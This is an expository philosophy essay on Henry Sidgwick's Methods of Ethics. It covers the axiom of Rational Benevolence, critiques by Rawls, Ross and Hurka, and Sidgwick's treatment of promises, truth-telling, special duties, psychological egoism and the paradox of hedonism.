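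Sidgwick signals that the "point of view of the universe" is a figure of speech by adding "if I may say so." Shaver, in *Sidgwick's Axioms and Consequentialism*, takes the phrase to mean a point of view from which I have no special concern for myself. Hurka notes that Sidgwick used it only twice in the body of the *Methods*, and that elsewhere he explained the good from this point of view as simply what everyone ought morally to desire and pursue.

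Sidgwick calls his deduction a necessary inference but does not spell it out. In Skelton's reconstruction, the claim of equal importance removes any ground for singling out one person's good, and the claim about rational beings supplies the duty to promote good. The conclusion replaces "bound as a rational being" with "morally bound", which changes nothing for Sidgwick because he thinks there is only one "ought". So most of the content of Rational Benevolence is already in the premise that a rational being must aim at good generally. Skelton also thinks Sidgwick worded the conclusion badly, because a man who cared nothing for his own good could satisfy it by caring equally little about everyone else's and doing nothing. He thinks the maxim should require people to promote the most good they can, whoever receives it.

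Shaver uses Rational Benevolence to explain why Sidgwick's standard favors equal shares when two plans produce the same total good, a preference that otherwise looks unmotivated. If every person's good has the same claim on me, I should aim at an equal amount for each, and may depart from this only when doing so produces more good.

### The plain man and the gap in Mill's proof

Few people think benevolence requires as much as Sidgwick's maxim does. Sidgwick gives a practical explanation for the difference. Each of us can usually do the most good by looking after a limited number of people, mainly those closest to us, so even someone who aimed at universal good would give them most of his attention. To set these practical considerations aside, Sidgwick imagines asking a "plain man" in a modern civilised society whether it could ever be morally right to seek his own happiness if this meant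 the certain sacrifice of another person's greater happiness, with no gain to anyone else. Sidgwick thinks the man would answer no without hesitation.

This is weak evidence. Hurka remarks that Sidgwick had not done an opinion survey, and quotes Parfit's verdict that the claim about the plain man is "simply false". Shaver adds that Sidgwick made his case easier by asking only about a conflict between the man's own happiness and another person's. The man might give the answer Sidgwick expected and still think it right to help his own child instead of doing slightly more good for a stranger. The words "morally right" may also influence his answer, since many people assume that morality disregards self-interest.

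In a reply to the philosopher Henry Calderwood, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sidgwick conceded that most plain men would probably say, at least at first, that they see the duties of truthfulness and good faith as clearly as those of Equity and Rational Benevolence. He thought they would be wrong about truthfulness and good faith. So their confidence about benevolence cannot show that it is an axiom, and Sidgwick has to rely on what he and his readers find when they reflect.

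Sidgwick needed Rational Benevolence partly because Mill's argument for utilitarianism had failed. Mill had said that the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it. He argued that each person desires his own happiness, so each person's happiness is a good to that person, and the general happiness is therefore a good to everyone together. Sidgwick replied that even if whatever people desire is desirable, it does not follow that each individual ought to aim at the general happiness. Suppose a community has three members, each of whom desires only his own happiness. Each desires a different part of the general happiness, and nobody desires the whole. Mill could not say that the group desires it, because a group cannot have a desire that none of its members has.

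Sidgwick thought that only something like Rational Benevolence could fill this gap. This is why he described utilitarianism as the final form that intuitionism tends to take when we insist on really self-evident first principles. He still had to show that universal good means universal happiness, which he left to the next chapter.

### How many intuitions the argument needs

Sidgwick never set out his whole case for utilitarianism as a list of premises, and his readers have counted the intuitions in it differently. Hastings Rashdall found three, J. M. E. McTaggart five and A. R. Lacey seven. Skelton argues for six:

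- Equity: different treatment requires a reasonable ground, and being a different individual is not one.
- Prudence: the time at which a good comes does not affect how much it counts.
- Equal importance: from the point of view of the universe, no individual's good matters more than another's.
- Aiming at good generally: a rational being is bound to promote good as such, and not just some part of it.
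- Hedonism: happiness, understood as a sum of pleasures, is the only ultimate good.
- Quantity: we should prefer a greater amount of pleasure to a smaller one.

Separating these is useful because a person can accept some and reject others. Someone who accepts the first four but not hedonism may think we should promote knowledge and virtue as well as happiness. Someone who doubts the principle of quantity may think it enough to do a reasonable amount of good. Skelton finds that principle in Sidgwick's lectures on T. H. Green, not in the *Methods*. Schneewind suggested that Sidgwick derived the duty to do the most good from his definitions of "right" and "good", but Skelton points out that Sidgwick thought "right" could not be defined and that his definition of "good" does not mention amounts.

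Skelton's reconstruction also has a negative premise, that reason does not direct us to follow certain rules without considering all the consequences. Sidgwick thought his examination of common-sense morality had established this. The only alternative in the argument is that reason directs us to promote the good without restriction. The six intuitions specify that this means promoting the greatest possible amount of happiness, no matter when it occurs or who has it. If Sidgwick's examination of the rules was faulty, the intuitions are not enough to establish utilitarianism.

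### Does the impartial standpoint give me a reason to adopt it?

An egoist can agree that his own good is no more important than anyone else's from the point of view of the universe. C. D. Broad, a later Cambridge philosopher, imagined him replying that he is not the universe, so it is not obvious that he should adopt its point of view. Similarly, the planner of a railway timetable has no reason to care more about my arriving on time than about anyone else's, but it does not follow that I should care about all the passengers equally.

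Skelton accepts this point about the claim of equal importance, which by itself implies nothing about how anyone should act. The reason to act comes from the claim that a rational being is bound to aim at good generally. This claim makes reasons agent-neutral, or the same for everyone. If my relief from pain is good, you have as much reason to bring it about as I do. An egoist thinks the basic reasons are agent-relative, so my good gives me a reason to act and your good gives you one. Sidgwick admitted that he could not argue a consistent egoist out of this position.

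Hurka shows why the comparison with Prudence does not work as an independent argument for impartial benevolence. The comparison is that if it is irrational to favour one part of my life over the rest, perhaps it is also irrational to favour one life over the others. But suppose someone says that my pleasures are only part of a whole that also includes my pains, and concludes that it is irrational to promote only the pleasures. We would answer that this is the wrong whole to consider, and an egoist can give the same answer about a whole that includes everyone's lives. The comparison can't prove anything until we know which wholes matter, and Sidgwick was relying on the axioms to settle that.

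Shaver tries to save the axioms by making them all conditional. On his reading, Rational Benevolence means that *if* I take a point of view from which I have no special concern for myself, I ought to aim at other people's good as much as my own. He cites the autobiographical note, where Sidgwick says it was reasonable from the point of view of the universe to prefer the greater good. An egoist could accept this and decline to take that point of view, so Sidgwick would no longer have to explain away his dissent. Hurka objects that the axiom contains no such condition, and neither does Sidgwick's later restatement of it as a precept to seek others' good no less than one's own. A conditional principle also could not conflict with egoism, but Sidgwick plainly thought his principle did.

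Hurka's reading fits the text better, but it leaves Sidgwick with a difficulty that Shaver's avoids. Nearly everyone can accept a conditional axiom, but it gives nobody a reason to be impartial, while an unconditional axiom gives everyone such a reason but is one the egoist denies. A utilitarian can reply that every series of reasons must stop somewhere, and that nothing is suspicious about stopping at the thought that another person's agony is as bad as mine and equally worth preventing. This is a fair defence of treating benevolence as a first principle, though it will not persuade anyone who does not already find it evident.

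### Adding up the goods of different people

John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that Sidgwick and other classical utilitarians treat a society as if everyone's desires belonged to a single person. A person can reasonably accept a loss now for a greater gain later, and utilitarians apply the same reasoning to a whole society. Rawls concluded that they do not take the distinction between persons seriously. Suppose Ann has a tooth treated today, which causes her 5 units of pain but spares her 8 next month. Her later relief makes up for the treatment. If she instead suffers 5 units to spare Ben 8, she gets nothing that makes up for her pain.

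Sidgwick's claim of equal importance does not depend on treating humanity as one large person, although in chapter xiii he does go from one person's good to universal good with the words "just as". The claim presupposes different individuals whose goods we can compare. A utilitarian can admit that Ann gets nothing in return, but he will add that Ben's greater pain is still the worse of the two, and that someone who can prevent only one of them should prevent Ben's. Rawls's own theory would sometimes require well-off people to give something up for the worst-off, who are different people. The distinction between persons therefore cannot by itself rule out weighing one person's loss against another's gain.

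The objection is harder to answer when the gains are small and spread over many people. In Scanlon's case, a man receives painful shocks during a World Cup match. The viewers' enjoyment may add up to more than his pain, but no viewer would lose anything comparable to what he is suffering if the broadcast were interrupted to help him. Shaver replies that Rational Benevolence gives us only some reason to wait for the end of the match, and that other duties may outweigh it. It is hard to deny that millions of people's enjoyment is at least some reason. But a utilitarian recognises no other duties, so if the viewers' total enjoyment does outweigh the man's pain, Sidgwick must conclude that we should wait. Shaver's reply therefore defends the axiom but not the theory that Sidgwick wanted to build on it.

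One can also hold that everyone's good is equally important without accepting Sidgwick's way of adding it up. Some philosophers, for instance, think that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, whoever that person may be. This view is impartial, but Sidgwick excludes it because he allows us to favour one person's good over another's only when more good is likely to result. Rawls's objection gives a reason to doubt that this restriction is self-evident. Sidgwick himself took the distinction between individuals to be fundamental, but he used it to defend egoism, not to question adding up different people's happiness.

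### All things considered, or only other things equal?

Ross introduced the idea of a prima facie duty, one that holds other things being equal but that a stronger duty can outweigh. In his example, I have promised to meet a friend but come across an accident whose victims I could help. I should help them, but the promise still counts, so I ought to feel some compunction about breaking it and may owe my friend something to make up for it. The duties to keep promises and to help people favor different actions here, but they do not contradict each other, because neither is a claim about what I should do all things considered.

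Hurka argues that Sidgwick never clearly grasped this idea and so held his opponents to a stricter standard than himself. When two common-sense rules conflicted, Sidgwick concluded that at least one needed an exception, and then objected that the rule with its exceptions no longer seemed self-evident. He did not apply the same test to Rational Benevolence. If this axiom holds only other things being equal, most people will agree that another person's good gives them a reason to act, but they can add that it is still wrong to lie or kill for a slightly better result. If it holds all things considered, it implies that we should always do whatever produces the most good, but then it is far from obvious. Sidgwick cited Kant as accepting the axiom, yet Kant plainly did not think that benevolence could justify lying or killing.

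Shaver and Skelton defend Sidgwick by suggesting that he could treat Rational Benevolence as a duty that holds other things being equal, and then argue that no other duty passes the tests. With no other duty to outweigh it, Rational Benevolence would decide every case. There is good evidence that Sidgwick sometimes saw the argument this way, since he says in Book IV that it shows the utilitarian principle to be one axiom without proving that it is the only or the supreme one. Hurka answers that utilitarianism would then rest on a long and disputable argument against all the other duties, so it could not have the certainty of an intuition. That argument must also hold every duty to the same standard. Shaver admits that Sidgwick cannot reject "keep your promises" for failing to settle conflicts with other duties, because Rational Benevolence, read this way, also fails to settle them.

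Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer reply on Sidgwick's behalf that, as Crisp reports, the duty to keep promises is too vague to be plausible even if it holds only other things being equal. Their objection goes beyond the complaint about conflicts because it concerns which promises bind us at all. Sidgwick had asked, for example, whether I must still keep a promise if circumstances have changed completely and the person I made it to has died and cannot release me. Hurka takes this problem seriously. If I can simply see that promises are binding, it seems I should also be able to see which ones are. Ross suggested that promises carry tacit conditions, such as that circumstances will not change too much, but people may disagree about what the parties tacitly accepted.

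This vagueness counts against treating promise-keeping as a precise axiom, but it does not show that promises have no weight of their own. Crisp quotes Ross as saying that if he could do equal good by keeping a promise or by helping someone to whom he had promised nothing, he would not hesitate to keep the promise. Many people would agree, even if they could not say exactly when a promise lapses. A utilitarian has to explain this judgement away, perhaps by saying that people are thinking of the trust that broken promises usually destroy. But in Ross's example the amounts of good are equal, so any loss of trust is already counted.

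### Rational Benevolence on Sidgwick's own tests

The axiom of Rational Benevolence is not especially clear. Skelton observes that someone might accept a duty to aim at good generally, then change his mind on learning that "good" means pleasure. People may also disagree about whether to aim at the good directly or to follow rules that usually promote it. Hurka adds that it is unclear whether we should maximise the total good in a population or the average. Sidgwick chose the total, but the axiom did not settle the question.

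In *Sidgwick's Argument for Utilitarianism and his Moral Epistemology* (2013), Skelton suggests a reply. Sidgwick admitted that his axioms were too abstract to determine particular duties. They are principles, and he needed further arguments to get from them to a method for deciding what to do. But adding hedonism and the rest of his case leads to utilitarianism, which can in principle answer every moral question. Sidgwick could say that the rules of common-sense morality lead to no such method unless we add something from outside it.

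Skelton himself sees two weaknesses in this defence. We often cannot work out which act will produce the most happiness, and Sidgwick has not shown that common-sense morality lacks the means to settle its own hard cases. A utilitarian may reply that his uncertainty is about facts, which we know how to investigate, whereas Ross's is about the weight of duties. Hurka asks why this difference should matter. Ross thought there is always a right answer about which duty is stronger, even when we cannot discover it, just as there is presumably a fact about which of two acts will cause more happiness.

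Applying the test of reflection, Sidgwick reports that the principle that he should not prefer his own lesser good to another person's greater good is as evident to him as the axiom that equals added to equals make equals. "I ought to speak the truth" does not seem as evident to him, since it seems to need further justification. He also believed that no theory about the origins of moral beliefs had discredited his axioms. Readers can only compare his report with their own reflections, and Ross's readers may find the duty to keep promises just as evident.

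Rational Benevolence is consistent with Equity, and with Prudence if Prudence only forbids favouring one time over another. If Prudence also requires each person to pursue their own greatest good regardless of the effect on others, the two conflict, and by Sidgwick's own rule at least one of them must contain an error. Hurka complains that Sidgwick should have said so in this chapter, where he presents the axioms as passing tests that the ordinary rules had failed, instead of leaving the problem to the end of the book.

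The test of agreement causes the most trouble. Sidgwick discusses only Clarke and Kant as evidence that moralists accept his axioms, and Hurka doubts that two philosophers can represent everyone else. The egoist denies that he is bound to aim at good generally, and Sidgwick did not think he had more reason to suspect the egoist of error than himself. Skelton concludes that Sidgwick should have been neutral about the intuitions behind utilitarianism instead of affirming them. When Sidgwick introduced the test, he said that such a disagreement should make one alternate between affirming a proposition and being neutral about it, which is very different from being certain.

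## How common-sense morality supports the utilitarian standard

Besides his appeal to axioms, which readers might not find self-evident, Sidgwick had a second argument for people who accept the ordinary moral rules and see no need for a deeper principle. He tried to show that the rules have exceptions, that they do not specify where the exceptions begin, and that people usually decide this by asking what will promote the general happiness. He examined the rules one by one in Book III of the *Methods* and drew the utilitarian conclusion in Book IV, chapter iii.

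In the second preface, Sidgwick described the morality of Book III as "my own morality as much as it is any man's". He stepped outside it only to criticise it impartially, or because he found it incomplete.

### When a promise binds

Sidgwick thought that, of all the common moral rules, the duty to keep promises had the strongest claim to be an axiom. The rule needs some qualifications, but he did not see this alone as a problem. Most people cannot define a circle as a line whose points are all equally far from the centre, but they accept the definition once someone explains it. In the same way, he expected everyone to agree that a promise binds only in the sense in which both parties understood it, that the person to whom it was made can cancel it, and that it cannot override a definite earlier obligation.

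People disagree about other qualifications. Suppose I promise to lend a man money after he tells me, falsely, that his business is sound. If we both understood that the loan depended on this statement, I am free of the promise. If I promised unconditionally but would have refused without the lie, most people would still release me. But the lie may have been only a minor reason for my promise. Or he may have merely kept quiet about his debts; Sidgwick notes that the law often allows a seller to keep quiet about defects in his goods. Or he may have been honestly mistaken. Sidgwick could find no settled opinion about which of these cases leave me obliged to lend the money.

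Changed circumstances raise similar doubts. If keeping a promise would now have effects that nobody foresaw, Sidgwick thinks everyone would agree that the person I made it to ought to release me. If he refuses, some people hold that I am still bound, and others that every promise carries an unspoken condition that things will stay much the same. If he has died, I may try to carry out his intention, but I have to guess what he would have wanted in a situation he never imagined. I may also believe that keeping the promise will injure him, though he disagrees. If I promised him something that I now know to be poison, I should certainly not hand it over because he is convinced that it is wholesome food. In less extreme cases it is unclear when my judgement should prevail over his.

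Sidgwick concluded that people who say without reservation that promises ought to be kept have not thought about such cases. He also concluded that breaking a promise is wrong because someone has relied on it, so the strength of the duty seems to depend on how much harm the disappointment would do.

In Book IV, Sidgwick uses this idea to explain the exceptions. A broken promise disappoints the person who received it and weakens his trust in other people, as well as the trust of everyone who hears about it. Hardly anything outweighs this harm when the engagement is definite and the circumstances are ordinary. The harm also explains why people condemn a man more strongly for letting down someone who relied on him than for breaking a pledge to give up drink. When circumstances have changed, the expectations that a broken promise disappoints are no longer the ones it created. Promises obtained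 by fraud are an exception because there would be more swindling if swindlers could count on their victims to keep their word.

The explanation of fraud is the weakest of these. A swindler might obtain a promise by lying and be bitterly disappointed if his victim breaks it. If nobody else will ever hear of the matter, breaking the promise will deter no one. On Sidgwick's account, the swindler's disappointment is then a reason to keep the promise, and the fraud itself is no reason to break it. Most people would say the swindler has no claim at all, because he lied. A utilitarian can answer that we learned this attitude from ordinary cases, where it is useful, but he is then correcting common opinion, not explaining it.

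### Telling the truth

Sidgwick thought it even easier to show that truth-telling is not an axiom. People disagree about what kind of duty it is. Kant held that we owe it to ourselves, because a liar destroys his own dignity. Others think that the hearer has a right to the truth but can forfeit it. Sidgwick remarked that if we may kill in self-defence, it would be strange if we were not allowed to lie for the same reason. He added that most people would lie to an invalid to spare him a dangerous shock, and that nobody objects to telling children fictions about matters they are better off not knowing. Once we allow kind lies, he saw no way to set their limits except by weighing the good each lie does against the damage to mutual trust.

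It is also unclear whether the duty concerns only what we say or also what we lead others to infer. In an example of Skelton's, a parent dismisses a childminder because he has found someone better, but tells her only that his schedule has changed. This is true, but he knows that she will draw a false conclusion. Conversely, someone might teach the six days of creation as history, without believing it, to convince people that they should rest one day in seven. Sidgwick found respectable people on both sides of this question and no accepted principle for deciding between them.

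An argument from Kant would rule out every exception to the rule against lying. If everyone knew that lying was permissible in certain circumstances, nobody would believe what people said in those circumstances, and the lies would be useless. Sidgwick gave three answers. First, the loss of trust may be welcome, since secrets are safer if people who ask prying questions expect to hear lies. Second, people can go on believing what they are told even when they know that lying is allowed. Jurors know that an advocate has to argue for his client, yet a skilful one can still persuade them that he thinks the man innocent. Third, an act that would be disastrous if everyone did it may still be right if the agent has good reason to think that few will copy him. Sidgwick thought that a conscientious person could seldom be sure of this, and the third answer also raises an awkward question about whether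 utilitarians should keep some of their reasoning private. Skelton points out that Kant, in a more moderate passage, allowed a lie to a robber who asks whether one has money at home and will take silence for a yes.

Most exceptions that a utilitarian would make are less troubling, because anyone in the same position could make them. Sidgwick's example is a man who lies when asked how he voted in a secret ballot. Misleading the questioner is useful, and if people stop believing such answers, this only helps to keep votes secret. These reasons hold for every voter, so a utilitarian would want everyone to follow a more complicated rule about truth-telling that allows such lies.

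In Book IV, Sidgwick claims that common-sense morality and utilitarianism agree even about which cases are doubtful. Deceiving a criminal may prevent harm, but a single lie can weaken the habit of truthfulness and set a bad example, so the utilitarian verdict is doubtful, as is the common-sense one. This agreement is weaker evidence for utilitarianism than it seems, because consequences are uncertain in almost any hard case, and a utilitarian can therefore nearly always report a doubt to match other people's.

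### A duty with its own weight

Hurka objects that Sidgwick moves too quickly from the premise that people take some account of consequences to the conclusion that they judge by consequences alone. If only happiness mattered, it would be right to lie to an invalid whenever the lie did slightly more good than the truth, but Hurka thinks most people would require the benefit to be large. This fits Ross's view that truth-telling is a duty with its own weight, which a great enough good can override. Hooker (2009), in *Sidgwick and Common–Sense Morality*, also suggests that common-sense rules are more appealing as considerations for or against an act than as final verdicts on it.

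Sidgwick could reply that only a large benefit is likely to make up for weakening the habit of truthfulness. But as in Ross's case of the promise, we can suppose that the amounts of good already include any loss of trust. If the lie still does slightly more good, a utilitarian must approve of it, whereas someone who follows Ross can refuse to tell it. Sidgwick never asks what his readers would think of such a case, so he has not tested the two views where they differ. People's hesitation does not favour him either, because Ross would also expect us to hesitate when two duties conflict and neither is obviously weightier.

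Promises are harder for Ross, even with his appeal to tacit conditions. He thought a condition applied if the other party would have accepted it when asked, but Hurka notes that some people will insist on actual acceptance. The two parties may also have sincerely understood the promise to include different conditions. Ross therefore still has to answer Sidgwick's questions about fraud and changed circumstances, though his failure to answer them is not evidence that appealing to happiness would.

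### Family, friends and benefactors

Some critics thought that utilitarians could not make sense of special duties, because if everyone's happiness counts equally, it seems that a mother should care for her own child no more than for any other. Sidgwick replied that these critics had misunderstood Bentham's formula, "everybody to count for one", which concerns how much each person's happiness is worth, not how each of us should divide our efforts. If people are happier on the whole when parents look mainly after their own children, a utilitarian will want parents to do so.

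Sidgwick gives several reasons for thinking that special duties to family, friends and benefactors promote the general happiness. Affection is one of the greatest sources of pleasure, and it also improves the help we give, because we try to find out what the people we love need. Most people can feel it strongly for only a few others. He thought that if they suppressed these attachments, they would feel for everyone only what Aristotle called "a watery kindness", which is too weak to overcome selfishness. Many of the services that family and friends provide are also hard to get in any other way. Children cannot pay for their own upbringing, and he knew of no better arrangement for it than the family. In private troubles people want advice only from real friends. Gratitude is useful because many people would not go out of their way to help others if nobody ever repaid them.

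Sidgwick adds that people come to rely on their families and friends, and that being let down is painful. This is a good reason to respect an established custom, but it would support almost any custom. If men were expected to provide for their sisters' children instead of their own, disappointing that expectation would hurt just as much. So this part of the argument does little to show that our own customs serve the general happiness. The other reasons do more to show this, though they depend on facts that may change. For example, Sidgwick thought it best for adults to expect to support themselves, but he made an exception for married women.

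Sidgwick admitted that his standard seems to demand more than ordinary benevolence does. He thought we usually have a reason not to give our spare money to the poor, because people who expect relief may stop providing for themselves. But this reason doesn't apply when a stranger suffers a sudden, unforeseeable calamity. Utilitarians must then help until further effort would take more happiness from themselves or others than it would save. They must also try to train their feelings so that love for a few people does not lead them to act against the general good.

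Sidgwick denied that the utilitarian standard conflicts with common-sense morality, which also tells us to love our neighbours as ourselves. But most people who revere that saying do not think they have done wrong if they give a flood victim a generous sum and keep the rest of their money. They would think it admirable, but not a duty, to give up almost as much of their own happiness as they save for others.

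### What the agreement is meant to prove

Sidgwick needed to show only that each accepted moral rule clearly tends to promote happiness, and he did not try to show that the rules are the best possible ones for it. If they were, he observed, becoming a utilitarian would make no practical difference. He compared the change he wanted to a craft becoming scientific. The craftsman's rules of thumb mostly work, and the scientist explains why and improves them. Sidgwick thought his case grew much stronger when the same principle also explained the exceptions to a rule, and when people who disagreed about a rule defended their versions of it by their effects. Husbands and wives who argue about what they owe each other, for instance, commonly appeal to how a proposed rule would affect happiness if everyone followed it.

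Sidgwick found further support for utilitarianism in the way moral standards vary. People expect more courage from a soldier than from a priest, and less candour from a diplomat than from most others. He cites the Scottish philosopher Dugald Stewart, who held that South Sea Islanders regarded theft as a slight offence because they needed little labour to live. Stewart also observed that people condemn lending at interest where there is little commerce, because the lender usually profits from a neighbour's hardship. Such explanations are easy to find after the fact, but Sidgwick claimed only a rough correlation between moral beliefs and their usefulness, and he admitted that some beliefs had outlived theirs.

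Sidgwick called common-sense morality unconsciously utilitarian, but he did not think that people had originally derived its rules from their effects on happiness. The further back he looked, the less aware people seemed to be of the connection between the two. Aristotle, for example, confined courage to the dangers of war. We can explain this by how much a Greek city's survival and its citizens' happiness depended on its soldiers, but Aristotle did not think of this explanation. Sidgwick therefore described utilitarianism as "the adult and not the germinal form of Morality".

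The economist and philosopher Adam Smith had already agreed that the qualities we approve of are useful, but he denied that we approve of them mainly because they are useful. Ross could similarly say that keeping promises is useful, but that promises may bind us for another reason.

### Does common sense count as evidence?

Scholars disagree about whether Sidgwick took this agreement as evidence that utilitarianism is true. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls reads him as using what Rawls calls reflective equilibrium, adjusting principles and considered judgements to each other until they fit. On this reading, utilitarianism is justified because it fits common-sense morality better than its rivals do. Schneewind also reads the argument of Book IV as giving the accepted rules some weight of their own, and Hooker finds in it some coherentism, the view that beliefs gain support from fitting together.

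Peter Singer replied to Rawls in 1974 that Sidgwick's case rests on self-evident principles. In some passages Singer treated the appeal to common sense as purely ad hominem, an argument from what an opponent already believes, but in others he allowed that common sense might lend the principles some support. Skelton denies that it lends them any. He relies on an 1879 article in which Sidgwick discussed how anyone could argue for a first principle. A principle inferred from something else is not really first, yet we ought to be able to offer reasons to people who disagree about it.

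Sidgwick's solution was to lead people from a narrower principle to a wider one. In Skelton's example, Zelda believes that we should avoid causing pain to rational beings. Amy asks her why a creature's rationality should affect how bad its pain is. Zelda decides that it shouldn't, and concludes that all pain should be avoided. Her old principle led her to the new one, but she now sees that the old principle was only a consequence of the new one. Skelton thinks Sidgwick treats common moral rules the same way. On this reading, utilitarianism justifies the rules, so using them as evidence for it would be circular.

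A follower of Rawls would deny that the argument is circular, because he thinks our considered judgements have some credibility before we find a principle behind them. That may be the better view of moral reasoning, but it is hard to find in Sidgwick, who says that the rules need a justification from elsewhere. The best contrary evidence is a remark in the first three editions that the argument of Book III, though effective, was "scarcely adapted to produce perfect conviction", which suggests that Book IV was supposed to add something. Skelton answers that Book IV was meant to win over readers who still disagreed. In his 2025 book, he is more willing to accept that agreement among competent judges can make an intuition more certain, but the judges he means are philosophers, not the general public.

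Rawls's reading would not help the utilitarian much in any case. If fit with common judgements is evidence, it also supports Ross's theory, which seems to fit better in the case of the invalid. On Skelton's reading, the argument has force only for people who want a complete system of morality. Someone who doubts that every conflict of duties has a single right answer has no reason to accept a principle merely because it would supply one. Sidgwick also admitted that the argument cannot persuade an egoist unless the egoist claims that his own happiness is good from the point of view of the universe, not just for him.

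## Whether people must act from impartial benevolence

Suppose a man can spend his savings on a long holiday or on an operation for a stranger, and the operation would produce far more happiness. He may not care enough about the stranger to give up the holiday. He may also doubt that he has sufficient reason to. People who say that egoistic motives make impartial morality impossible often confuse these two obstacles, but either can occur without the other. The man might admit that he ought to pay for the operation and still book the holiday, or he might pay out of pity while thinking it unreasonable. Sidgwick found the doubt about reasons much harder to answer, since he thought it reasonable for people to put their own happiness first. He was more confident about motives, because he thought that people often act for the sake of others and that utilitarianism does not require them to be moved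 by the general happiness all the time.

### Do people desire only their own pleasure?

If psychological egoism were true, it would seem pointless to tell anyone to aim at other people's happiness. Sidgwick replied that even then people might do their duty, because what pleases someone can depend on what he thinks right. A conscientious man who enjoys acting rightly could seek his own pleasure and do his duty in the same act.

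Bentham's stricter version of the theory holds that everyone necessarily does whatever he believes at the time will bring him the greatest happiness. Sidgwick agreed that if this were so, reason could not direct us to do anything else. But it could not direct us to pursue our own happiness either, because a rule that nobody can break is not a precept. Bentham's theory would therefore undermine rational egoism as well as utilitarianism. Few hedonists held the theory in this form. Mill, for example, admitted that people ruin their health for bodily pleasures while knowing that health is the greater good. Sidgwick rejected the theory itself in the first edition. He later changed his mind about how it bears on ethics, and warned in his second preface that the new section "directly contradicts" the old one.

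Psychological hedonism owes part of its appeal to an ambiguity in the word "pleasant." Mill wrote that desiring a thing and finding it pleasant are two names for the same fact. We do say that a man does "as he pleases" when we mean only that he chooses. If "pleasant" means whatever attracts the will, it is a tautology that everyone, even a martyr, desires what is pleasant. Sidgwick wanted to test a different claim, that people desire nothing except feelings of their own.

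Butler thought it was impossible to desire only pleasure. In his view, pleasure consists in satisfying a desire for something else, such as food, honour or another person's good, so someone who desired only pleasure would have nothing to take pleasure in. Sidgwick thought Butler had overstated his case. A smell or a piece of music can please someone without satisfying a desire, and we can imagine a creature that desired only such pleasures. So Sidgwick relied instead on observing what people actually desire.

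Sidgwick began with hunger, which he took to be an impulse to eat. A hungry person may also have a separate desire for the pleasure of eating. A gourmand wants this pleasure so much that he makes himself hungry on purpose, then holds back at the table to make the meal last. Some writers thought that hunger was a pain and that we eat to end it. Sidgwick answered that he did not normally find hunger painful. He added that people who want to escape the pain of an unsatisfied desire often try to suppress the desire rather than satisfy it.

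Sidgwick argued similarly about sympathy. If pity were only a wish to end my own distress at someone's suffering, I could usually satisfy it most easily by thinking about something else. People do feel tempted to do this, and they can tell the temptation apart from the wish to help. A true story of suffering may even excite us pleasantly on the whole, as a tragedy does, and still make us want to relieve the sufferer at some sacrifice to ourselves. In that case we have, on balance, no distress of our own to escape.

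People also make real sacrifices. Sidgwick mentions men who gave up their lives for posthumous fame without imagining that they would be there to enjoy it. Someone who serves truth or freedom may believe that the joy of serving it outweighs everything he gives up, but he may also serve it while believing that it does not.

One could reply that people always aim at pleasure unconsciously. Sidgwick admitted that this is hard to disprove, since getting what we want usually brings some pleasure, but he thought it equally hard to prove. If we ignore conscious desires, we can only look at bodily movements, which seem to serve survival more than pleasure. Another theory was that infants desire only pleasure and learn to desire other things by association. Sidgwick found no evidence for this, and children seemed to him more impulsive and less calculating than adults. Even if the theory were true,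 it would not show that adults desire only pleasure.

Sidgwick's evidence is mostly introspective, and people can be wrong about their own motives. A donor who thinks he is acting from pity may really want admiration. But psychological egoism is a claim about every desire, so Sidgwick needs only some of the apparent exceptions to be real. His argument is strong enough to refute the theory, though it leaves open how many people care about strangers, or how much.

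### The paradox of hedonism

Before a game starts, most players do not much care who wins. They want the excitement of the contest, but will not get much of it unless they come to want to win. A man who finds his life dull may similarly take up scientific or charitable work just to have something to do. He is likely to find it tedious until he begins to care about the results.

Sidgwick's "fundamental paradox of Hedonism" is that the impulse towards pleasure defeats its own aim if it is too strong. The paradox affects most active pleasures but hardly affects passive ones. A glutton can enjoy his dinner while thinking only about the pleasure of eating, but students need curiosity to enjoy their studies fully, and artists absorbed in their work seem to forget the pleasure it gives them. The pleasures of benevolence also depend on wanting to do good to others for their own sake. Sidgwick cites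 Francis Hutcheson, an eighteenth-century moralist, who thought that we can cultivate an affection because we expect to enjoy it, though we cannot produce it at will. Once we have it, the affection is a real concern for someone else, even if our motives for cultivating it were selfish.

Sidgwick thought the paradox made rational egoism "self-limiting" but did not refute it. A sensible egoist will often put his own happiness out of mind. This is not very hard, because people constantly become so absorbed in the means to an end that they forget the end. He can think about his happiness again from time to time, and Sidgwick thought that most people are happiest when they alternate between aiming at their own happiness and aiming at other things. Even a man who cared only about his own pleasure could develop other interests by working at something for long enough.

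Sidgwick allowed one exception, a joy that some people describe as coming from giving oneself up completely, in religion or in love. An egoist cannot have it, because nobody can both want to secure his own happiness and be willing to lose it. Sidgwick thought this joy too rare to be a serious objection. Someone who has felt it may disagree, but to persuade an egoist she would have to show that he could feel it and that it is worth more than the pleasures he would give up for it.

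### Doing what one judges to be right

People can act for others because they judge it right, as well as from benevolent feelings. Sidgwick thought that judging an act to be right gives a rational being some impulse to do it, though in human beings this impulse is perhaps not usually the strongest. He took words such as "ought" and "duty" to imply that this impulse can conflict with others. If a being had no impulses contrary to reason, we could call its acts reasonable, but we could not sensibly say that it had duties.

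The feeling that goes with this impulse varies from person to person. In an egoist it is usually a calm self-love, while a utilitarian's wish to do what is reasonable is commonly mixed with sympathy and enthusiasm for humanity. Others feel reverence for God's authority, or self-respect, or admiration for virtue as something beautiful. Sidgwick did not think ethicists had to choose between these feelings, as long as each led people to do what is right. He said the same of a man who does his duty only for the pleasure he expects from it, though he admitted we would not call him strictly virtuous.

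On Sidgwick's view, if the man with the savings judges that he ought to pay for the operation, he will feel some impulse to pay, but he may want the holiday more. His weakness would not show that his judgement was false. It is less clear that the judgement must move him at all. Someone who is severely depressed may know that she ought to answer a friend's letter and feel no inclination to do so. Sidgwick could reply that she is not fully rational then, because his claim is about rational beings as such. But if we count people as rational only when their judgements move them, his claim becomes true by definition and does not describe how people actually behave.

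### The standard and the motive

Sidgwick denied that utilitarianism requires people to act out of love for all mankind in order to act rightly. Such a requirement would make the theory unworkable for most people. If people produce more happiness when they act from other motives, utilitarians have good reason to prefer those motives.

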